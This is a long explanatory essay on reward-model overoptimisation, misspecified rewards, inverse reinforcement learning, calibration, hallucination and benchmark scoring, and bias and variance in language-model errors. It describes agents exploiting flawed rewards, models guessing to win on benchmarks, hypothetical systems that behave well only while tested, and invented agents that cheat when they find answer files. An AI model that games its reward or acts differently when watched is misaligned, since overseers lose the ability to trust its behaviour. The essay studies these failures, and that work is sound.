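Language-model developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. This proxy is itself a fitted model, and the result can suffer from noise and structural failure at once. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the optimisation gets stronger.

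Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgments would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels had no random errors. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

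In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original answers, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000.

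The fall in the gold score is the best evidence about its cause. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, the gold score would keep rising with it, as in the table of winners above. So either the noise was more extreme than that or the cause was structural. Gao and colleagues think extremal failure was mainly responsible, because optimisation pushed the answers away from those the reward model had trained on.

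Not all of the error was misspecification. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so part of the problem was approximation error. More comparisons also helped, which points to estimation error. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, whereas using four times as many comparisons did substantially better, so the reward model needed more information rather than more training. Limited data had left it wrong about unusual answers, and the optimiser found those answers. Gao and colleagues also calculate that collecting fresh comparisons in k rounds during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by βd × log k, assuming that the constants stay the same from round to round. Doing so would not reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

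The experiment could not detect any gap between the gold model and what people want, because it defined the gold score as the truth. A developer using real human labels has to worry about both gaps. A proposal discussed two sections later splits bias in a similar way, into a part from training and a part from the goal.

### Several reward models at once

If a reward model's errors come from limited data or an unlucky random seed, training several models should help, because an answer that one model wrongly scores highly may get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a set-up like Gao's. Each answer was scored conservatively, for example by the lowest score that any model in the group gave it. This almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning it reduced overoptimisation,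 and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

Later that year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. Groups of reward models that differed from the start of their initial training did better than groups that differed only in the final stage. But neither kind ended the exploitation, because all the models in a group shared some errors.

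A simple calculation shows how much shared error limits the benefit. If each of k models has error variance σ² and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the overestimate of the top-scoring of 1,000 equally good answers from 3.2σ to 2.5σ. Averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 2.3σ. Averaging election polls has the same limit, but an optimiser makes the problem worse because it searches for answers that all the models overrate.

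All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. The measured curves may depend on model size, though the distinction between individual and shared error does not. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas could fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the systems they tested could not do.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the structural problem more directly by deliberately writing wrong rewards. They wrote nine for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing a video game) and trained agents of different sizes on each reward.

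One agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim is to keep average journey times short, but the reward is average speed. With a small network, the agent merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. With a larger one, it stopped on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these it fell abruptly at some threshold. It fell in one of the four cases where the specified reward only gave the wrong weight to the right considerations, and in three of the four where it used the wrong concept, such as speed instead of journey time. It also fell in the remaining case, where the specified reward measured speed only near the junction. Nine hand-built examples are too few to establish a rate, and the 2025 result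 on means and ends shows that bad weights can be disastrous too.

The pandemic task gives the clearest contrast with estimation error. The agent's reward ignored the political cost of restrictions. When Pan and colleagues let the agent test more of the population for infection, it scored about the same on its own reward and slightly worse on the true one. Greater capability did not always do harm. In the video game, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also earned more points, because surviving took them past more checkpoints.

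Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which seems to conflict with these results. But they compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, so they could easily have missed a threshold. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can stop optimising before the true result gets worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because human preferences are too complex for anyone to know how the proxy's errors are distributed. It concludes that optimisation should be limited on principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several earlier proposals for limiting optimisation. Gao's successful forecast suggests that the turning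 point is sometimes predictable, but the forecast relied on gold scores, which developers lack outside such experiments. The abrupt falls in Pan's study are harder to predict, even when the true reward is known.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Instead of writing a reward, a developer can try to infer it from people's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Usually the assumption is that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. If that is wrong, the inferred goals can be wrong even when the predictions are good. The general reason, which Steinhardt gives in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, is that models are fitted to predict recorded data, and goals are never recorded.

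Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last. They used a standard model to infer her preferences from her choices each day. Each day she waited made the model's error worse, and after six days it was very confident that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding a day's tedious work. When she wrote the paper, the model attributed the whole sequence to random slips, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started. A second model allowed that Alice might give extra weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never became confident that she did not care.

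Predictive accuracy may not reveal that a model is wrong about a person's motives. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but with two small mistakes about the plan it will score lower than the wrong model. Errors can also arise when a model leaves out what a person knows. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may appear to have wanted a walk.

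A capable learner can correct a bad behavioural model when the data favour the right one, as Alice's did to some extent. One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that such a learner would try other models until one fitted, as it would replace a straight line with a parabola. But several models may fit, because behaviour depends on both goals and habits of choice, and different combinations can produce the same actions, just as different values of efficiency and friction fitted the simple machine equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate goals from habits of choice. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including hypothetical ones, but concedes that it is unclear how to train for this.

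*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred goals become useless. It assumes unlimited data, so estimation error plays no part. In the paper, a behavioural model is robust to a given deviation if the inferred reward still leads to the right conclusions about which behaviour is best. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any deviation. The common "Boltzmann" model, which assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, still identifies the best behaviour as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Alice does not meet the second condition, because on most days she does the wrong thing.

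Ranking all possible behaviours correctly is harder than identifying the best one. For ranking, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a mistake about how consistent people are. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how heavily people discount the future or how their actions affect the world.

Those theorems count any difference in the conclusions, however slight, as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one. It uses a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all behaviours the same way. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, since doubling every reward changes no decision, while two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. The paper finds that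 very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often real people's behaviour would mislead the method so badly. Simulated people like Alice can help answer that, because their true goals are known, but only if they deviate from the standard model in the ways real people do.

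## What confidence scores show and what they hide

Outside a simulation, people rarely know the right answer when a model gives them a prediction. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score, such as a probability or a measure of how much several models disagree. Ideally, the score should be low wherever the model is wrong. Common scores catch some errors well, but most miss errors that a model makes consistently.

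### Checking stated probabilities

Calibration is the usual test of a stated probability. To check it, an analyst groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities and compares each group's average with how often the event happened. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 1,000 forecasts:

| Average stated probability | Number of forecasts | How often the event happened | Gap (percentage points) |
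|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 15% | 5 |
| 30% | 200 | 30% | 0 |
| 70% | 100 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 300 | 80% | 10 |

This forecaster's probabilities are too extreme at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (forecasts in group / all forecasts) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

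In the example it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

The ECE is itself an estimate. If a group contains only 20 forecasts of 30%, the observed frequency will typically be about 10 points off even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance errors don't cancel across groups, and small tests make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. The ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a group. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to all its answers about medicine and law, and gets 90% of the medical ones and 50% of the legal ones right. If half the answers are medical and half are legal, the gap is zero.

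A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. A second forecaster who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half also has an ECE of zero if it rains on 10% and 50% of those days. The second has a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21. For calibrated forecasts, the Brier score equals the variance of the outcome (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) minus the variance of the forecasts, which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.04 for the second.

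The first forecaster's model is badly misspecified because it is a horizontal line, which cannot represent any difference between days. A model like this can still be perfectly calibrated, and a century of extra weather records would only confirm its 30% forecast.

### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

Calibration describes a whole set of past forecasts. To estimate the uncertainty of a single new prediction, developers often look at whether several fitted models agree on it. In a deep ensemble, they train several neural networks on the same data with different random seeds. For an input x, each network m predicts an average outcome f_m(x) and a noise variance s_m²(x). The ensemble combines them as

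total variance = average of s_m²(x) + variance of f_m(x) across the networks

The first term is supposed to capture irreducible noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second what the networks have yet to learn (epistemic uncertainty). If five networks predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and each estimates a noise variance of 4, the total is 4 + 2 = 6. More training data should bring the five predictions together and leave only the 4.

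A Bayesian neural network uses the same formula, but the predictions come from parameter settings drawn from the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for networks, so developers approximate it. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction with a single network, switching off random parts of it each time.

With either approach, the second term falls to zero when the fitted models agree, even if they are wrong. Cervera and colleagues tested a Bayesian network on data with two possible outcomes, using the same fixed-width bell curve that led the car to drive between the lanes. The network's uncertainty about the model vanished within the range of the training data, just as the straight line's intervals shrank around the wrong value. A network that could also adjust the curve's width correctly estimated the large variance. In the driving example, a large variance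 would at least warn the driver, but only a more flexible distribution could represent both lanes.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors when the network family contains the true function. In an example from Jiménez and colleagues, regularisation flattens part of a curve. The true curve swings up and down more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4, then declines smoothly. The noise variance is x⁴, so there is almost no noise on the left, where the curve swings, and a lot on the right, where it is smooth.

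All ten networks in a deep ensemble flattened the swings on the left in much the same way, so their predictions differed little there. The ensemble also estimated substantial noise in a region that had almost none.

The false noise results from how a network learns the variance. Training rewards a variance that matches the squared gaps between the outcomes and the network's own predictions, so on average

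estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (true average − predicted average)²

Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and all ten networks miss the true average by 0.5 in the same direction. Each network then estimates a noise variance of 0.26, and the disagreement term is zero. A user would conclude that all the error comes from inherent randomness, but a better model could remove nearly all of it.

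Jiménez and colleagues also argue that each method captures only part of the variance. They trained 200 networks as a reference, using ten seeds on each of 20 fresh data sets. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within the ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance across fresh data sets and seeds | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Bias of the ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 |

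With 100 training points, the ensemble's variance of 0.007 corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 0.08, well below the bias of 0.147. The ensemble's variance is also only about a sixth of the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this gap to training all ten networks on the same data, so the networks cannot show how different data would have changed the predictions. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the seed accounted for more of the reference variance than the data did at almost every input. Training each network on a different resample of the data also did not raise the ensemble's variance, which was 0.006.

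With 100 training points, two Bayesian methods instead reported variances more than 50 times the reference value, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to a failure to learn the curve. They advise users to treat such estimates as a lower bound on the error that could be reduced, but that advice suits deep ensembles better than these two methods. Jiménez and colleagues found the same problems in data on the length of New York taxi trips, so the results do not depend on one artificial curve.

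### Predicting the error directly

If agreement between models can hide an error, a more direct approach is to learn where the model has been wrong. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, do this with a second model. They take examples with known outcomes that the main model has not trained on, record its error on each, and train the second model to predict the size of the error from the input. Then they subtract the noise:

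estimated reducible error = predicted error − estimated irreducible noise

In the example above, where every network misses by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.26. Subtracting the true noise of 0.01 leaves 0.25, the square of the 0.5 miss. The estimate therefore includes bias as well as variance.

The noise estimate must come from outside the main model, though. The ensemble's own estimate was also 0.26, and subtracting it would leave zero. Lahlou and colleagues suggest measuring the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists do when they replicate experiments. When that is impossible, they leave the noise in and treat the predicted error as an upper limit. The upper limit can still be used to rank cases from safest to riskiest if the noise is similar everywhere.

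They illustrate the method with a Gaussian process fitted to the two ends of a curve. The fitted model greatly underestimated its uncertainty in the middle. When they added five points there, the reported uncertainty fell to almost zero everywhere, even though the earlier fit had been overconfident. From the errors at such points, the second model learned that small reported variances in the middle had gone with large mistakes, and it gave more reasonable estimates.

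The method requires correct answers for cases like the ones that matter, and a developer may not have them. The second model can also be misspecified or have estimation error. If the known outcomes share a fault with the training data, as they would if both came from the same unrepresentative survey, the fault will not appear as an error.

### Language models that change their answers

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so comparing the words of two answers says little about whether they agree. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues proposed a measure called semantic entropy, which compares meanings. It takes several answers to the same question from one model and groups those that mean the same, which another language model checks by asking whether each answer implies the other. In its simplest version, with p as the share of answers in a group, the measure is

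semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × log p

Ten answers that all name Paris in different words give a semantic entropy of zero. An even split between two cities gives 0.69, and ten different cities give 2.30.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that semantic entropy would catch. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the end of 2024, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so all three were wrong. Because the three answers all differ, their semantic entropy is 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

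They also asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, but the correct answer is 1. The semantic entropy here is at most 0.69, compared with 2.30 for ten different answers, and it would have been zero if the model had said 2 every time. Semantic entropy measures rerun variance, so it cannot detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and do not claim that it finds consistent ones. Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms, because a model asked to name a French river might give ten different correct answers.

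Putting the question to several different models may expose a repeated falsehood, but only if the other models do not share it.

### Why language models make things up

Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation that covers both the birthday and the letter count. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text, and assume that the text contains no false statements.

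They show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose an analyst uses the model as a classifier, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The analyst tests this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (valid answers / possible false answers) − δ

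For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is tiny. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that passes the threshold and the share of real text that does. It is a weak measure of miscalibration. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could match the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. If the model cannot tell which birthdays are right, the classifier is wrong half the time, and nearly every birthday the model states will be false.

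A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match text in which people state birthdays. A pretrained model that is well calibrated in this sense must therefore make some errors.

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can only learn those that appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from that text using the share of facts that appear exactly once. Removing a random statement from the data leaves no trace of its fact only if the fact appeared once, so this share approximates the chance that the next fact somebody asks about is missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More text about the same people would reduce this estimation error, but no change to the model's design would.

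Other errors, called approximation errors, arise because a model cannot represent the pattern. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so it will get at least one of "her mind" and "his mind" wrong, however much text it trains on.

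Kalai and colleagues put the letter count in the same category, which they call "poor models". DeepSeek-V3 received the word in four pieces (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. However, the category also includes models that could represent the pattern but fit it badly, so it mixes approximation error with estimation error. R1's single success does not show which error caused V3's failure. Real training text also contains false statements, which a model may learn as accurately as it learns true ones.

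### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance when they train it further after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. The score is a misspecified proxy because users are usually worse off with a confident falsehood than with no answer.

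An OpenAI chart shows that GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with test scoring having caused the change, but the chart covers only one model and cannot establish the cause.

They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. If a right answer earns one point, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. They recommend adding such penalties to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

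### Guessing rates in late 2026

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built a penalty for wrong answers into AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The two highest rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

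| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

These rates leave out correct answers, so they are not the shares of all questions that each model got wrong. The firm's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps to show the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answered more questions correctly (68%) but had a net score of only 46. It must have answered about 22% wrongly, over four times Gemini's share, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%.

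Differences this large probably come from how developers train their models to handle uncertainty. A shortage of rare facts would explain why a model does not know an answer, but not why it guesses instead of saying so. The results also depend on the questions. Version 1.1 removed those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the first version's.

A well-calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, answers them all, and gets 75 right. Its calibration is perfect, and answering was the right choice under the net score, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because the rate covers only the 25 questions it didn't answer correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to every one of them. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate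 of 0%.

The rate also does not separate guesses from false beliefs. An invented date and a common error repeated from the training text each count as one wrong answer. Asking every question several times would help distinguish them, because a model is likely to change an invented date between attempts but repeat a learned error.

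## Bias and variance measured in language models

Researchers can easily ask a language model the same question many times to separate the mistakes it repeats from those it makes only sometimes. Hägele and colleagues did this on a large scale to learn how AI systems fail. A capable system might consistently do the wrong thing, as if pursuing a goal nobody intended, or it might be what they call a "hot mess", whose failures serve no goal. They count the first kind of failure as bias and the second as variance.

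### Thirty answers to each question

For each question, they estimate the squared bias and the variance of a model's answers. They then add up both over all the questions and calculate

error-incoherence = total variance / (total squared bias + total variance)

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time. A value of 1 means that its answers average out to the truth, so all the error comes from their spread.

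Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all available by mid-2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-Bench), and answered questions about topics such as their own disconnection. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question because their estimates stabilized at about that number. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the sample questions shown in the prompt, so the variance on those tests includes both variation between reruns and sensitivity to the prompt.

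Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so squared error needs adapting. One version writes each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. Suppose option A is correct and the model picks it 40% of the time:

| How often the model picks A, B, C and D | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
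| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, but the second model spreads its wrong answers over three options instead of one. Hägele and colleagues use a version based on KL divergence for their main results and report similar patterns with both versions.

### Longer attempts, less consistent errors

On every type of task, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have caused this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a much higher variance share but nearly the same accuracy.

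When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example for its high variance. They also removed the answer options from such questions and compared the meanings of the free-text replies. Like the multiple-choice answers, these replies generally varied more when the reasoning was longer, but the researchers could not measure bias without a right answer.

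Comparing runs on the same question controls for its difficulty but not for its structure. There may be plausible short arguments for only one or two of the options, but plausible long arguments for any of them. Answers from longer runs would then be spread over more options, whichever model produced them. In the table above, a change of that kind raises the variance share from 40% to 60% without changing accuracy. If this explains the result, length still predicts where inconsistent errors will occur, but reasoning for longer does not cause them.

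Deliberately changing the length of a model's reasoning is a better test of cause. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is evidence against the idea that extra thinking by itself makes errors less consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to go back and correct mistakes, which may outweigh any harm from the extra length.

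### Mixed results for larger models

On the general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, had lower bias and lower variance. On the easier questions, variance fell faster than bias as model size increased, so its share of the error dropped. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias and its share tended to rise, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 models the variance share did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted the variance share much better than size did.

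Hägele and colleagues also cite a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single set of goals. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the survey records impressions of behaviour in general and gives little evidence about how a system's errors divide into bias and variance.

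Hägele and colleagues' third piece of evidence on the effect of model size is a toy experiment. They trained small transformers (the standard design for language models), with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves in small steps towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They conclude that the models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

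The variance in this experiment is the spread across starting points. Each model always took its most probable next step, so a second run from the same point would have followed the same path. A model could therefore show high variance even if it always failed the same way from a given starting point. If the starting points surround the target evenly, even a model that never moved would have almost no bias, because its end points would average out to the target.

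### Averaging and voting

Averaging several answers should reduce rerun variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. They divided the answers into groups of up to 32 and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option within a group. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 60% of the error, averaging ten answers cuts the total error by 54%, and variance makes up 13% of what remains.

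Unlike averaging, voting keeps only the most common answer. In the first row of the table above, the most common answer is the wrong option, B, so a vote over many runs would nearly always pick B and accuracy would fall from 40% towards zero. In the second row, the most common answer is the correct option, A, so accuracy would rise towards 100%. A high variance share therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Hägele and colleagues also point out that an agent often cannot undo an action and try again, which makes averaging impractical for many of the tasks where consistency matters most.

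### Learning the wrong goal well

Bias itself can come from two places. Hägele and colleagues write

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first term is the average gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. It combines approximation error with any estimation error that the model repeats at every query. The second term, goal misspecification, is the gap between the training objective and the one people intended.

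The researchers believe that their tasks involved no meaningful bias_spec, since each had a clear correct answer or a set of software tests. They worry that bias_spec would dominate where developers specify the goal badly, because greater capability would shrink variance and bias_mesa towards zero without correcting the goal. The measured rise in variance share therefore doesn't show how a system will behave when its developers have rewarded the wrong thing.

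The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose a model falls short of its training objective by 2 units, while the objective overshoots what people want by 3, so the total bias is 1. If further training closes the first gap, the bias rises to 3 and the squared bias rises from 1 to 9. A model can therefore get better at its training objective and worse at what people want, as some of the agents trained on deliberately wrong rewards did.

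### Objections and a partial retreat

The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the variance share reveals little about how dangerous a system is. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, but that would not make it safe. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The share measures how much of the error comes from variance, not how large the errors are or how much harm they do.

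The post also argues that bias is not always a sign of a wrong aim. The smallest models in the toy experiment missed the target because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming elsewhere. Their bias fell with size because they became more capable, so the fall is poor evidence about whether a highly capable system would have the right goal. The post adds that the share of variance stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments.

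In the comments, one reader defends the link to safety. If a system's skills carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do, its failures should be consistent, because a competent agent with a wrong goal will usually find the same best action each time. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence against that combination, though the reader calls this evidence extremely weak. The post's author replies that a deceptive system would look friendly during any measurement, whatever the measured share. The reader's argument seems right for a system that openly pursues one wrong goal, but it fails for one that behaves well whenever someone is testing it, since such a system would produce few errors to measure.

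One of the study's authors also replied there and conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study did not measure whether the errors within a single run were consistent with each other. For example, an agent might pick a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and pursue it competently to the end. Its errors would look like variance across runs, but anyone affected by a single run would face a system that consistently pursued a wrong goal.

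In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent, and that their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks. They still think the results make it relatively more important to study badly chosen training goals. That conclusion depends on the mid-2025 models being a guide to later ones. The 2026 studies discussed below include newer models, but none repeats the test of reasoning length.

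### The arithmetic of rare failures

The objection about harm is easiest to see with failures that either happen or do not. Score a run as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, so that the ideal score is always 0. If the system fails in a fraction p of its runs on one task, its average score is p, and

squared bias = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

total squared error = p

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, the variance share of its error is 1 − p. An agent that deletes a customer's database in one run out of a hundred has a variance share of 99%, and so does one that misspells a file name equally often. Hägele and colleagues used the same calculation for software repair, where each test either passes or fails.

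For several tasks with the same number of runs each, the formula becomes

variance share = (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

Here p̄ is the failure rate over all runs, and ρ is the correlation, across tasks, between the results of two runs of the same task. ρ is 0 if every task has the same failure rate and 1 if each task either always fails or never does. Suppose a system's pooled failure rate over 25 scenarios is 4%. If it fails every time in one scenario and never in the others, all the error is bias. If it fails 4% of the time in each scenario, 96% of the error is variance.

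In this formula, a higher failure rate by itself lowers the variance share by making the first factor smaller. The reasoning-length result therefore doesn't follow simply from harder tasks producing more mistakes, as critics often claim. If the share still rises on longer software tasks, ρ must have fallen, meaning that failures there are less concentrated on tests the model always fails.

Other pooled rates can be more informative. Suppose a tester measures how often each of three AI agents cheats, again over 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each. The table gives the lowest and highest variance shares consistent with each invented rate.

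| Agent | Runs in which the agent cheats | Lowest possible variance share | Highest possible variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 80% | 99% |
| B | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Agent B's pooled rate does not show whether its squared error is mostly bias or mostly variance, but the rates for agents A and C narrow the range. Even if all of agent A's cheating took place in one scenario, it would cheat in only 20% of the runs there, so at least 80% of its squared error is variance. Agent C cheats so often that at least 60% of its squared error is bias. As systems improve on a fixed set of scenarios, their remaining failures will eventually count as mostly variance purely because of this arithmetic.

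Rates for each scenario would narrow these ranges, but the result would still depend on what counts as the same scenario. For example, if an agent cheats whenever it finds a file of answers, and it finds one in 4% of runs, then 96% of its squared error is variance, even though it follows a strict rule. If the testers grouped the runs by whether the agent had found the file, all of the error would be bias.

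### Mistakes that models share

Putting a question to several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if they picked wrong options at random |
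|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and design.

The last column is a low baseline because mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the wrong options. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistakes and the others 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option in 53.5% of the cases where both are wrong. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. Either way, agreement between two models is weaker evidence of truth than it appears to a user comparing their answers.

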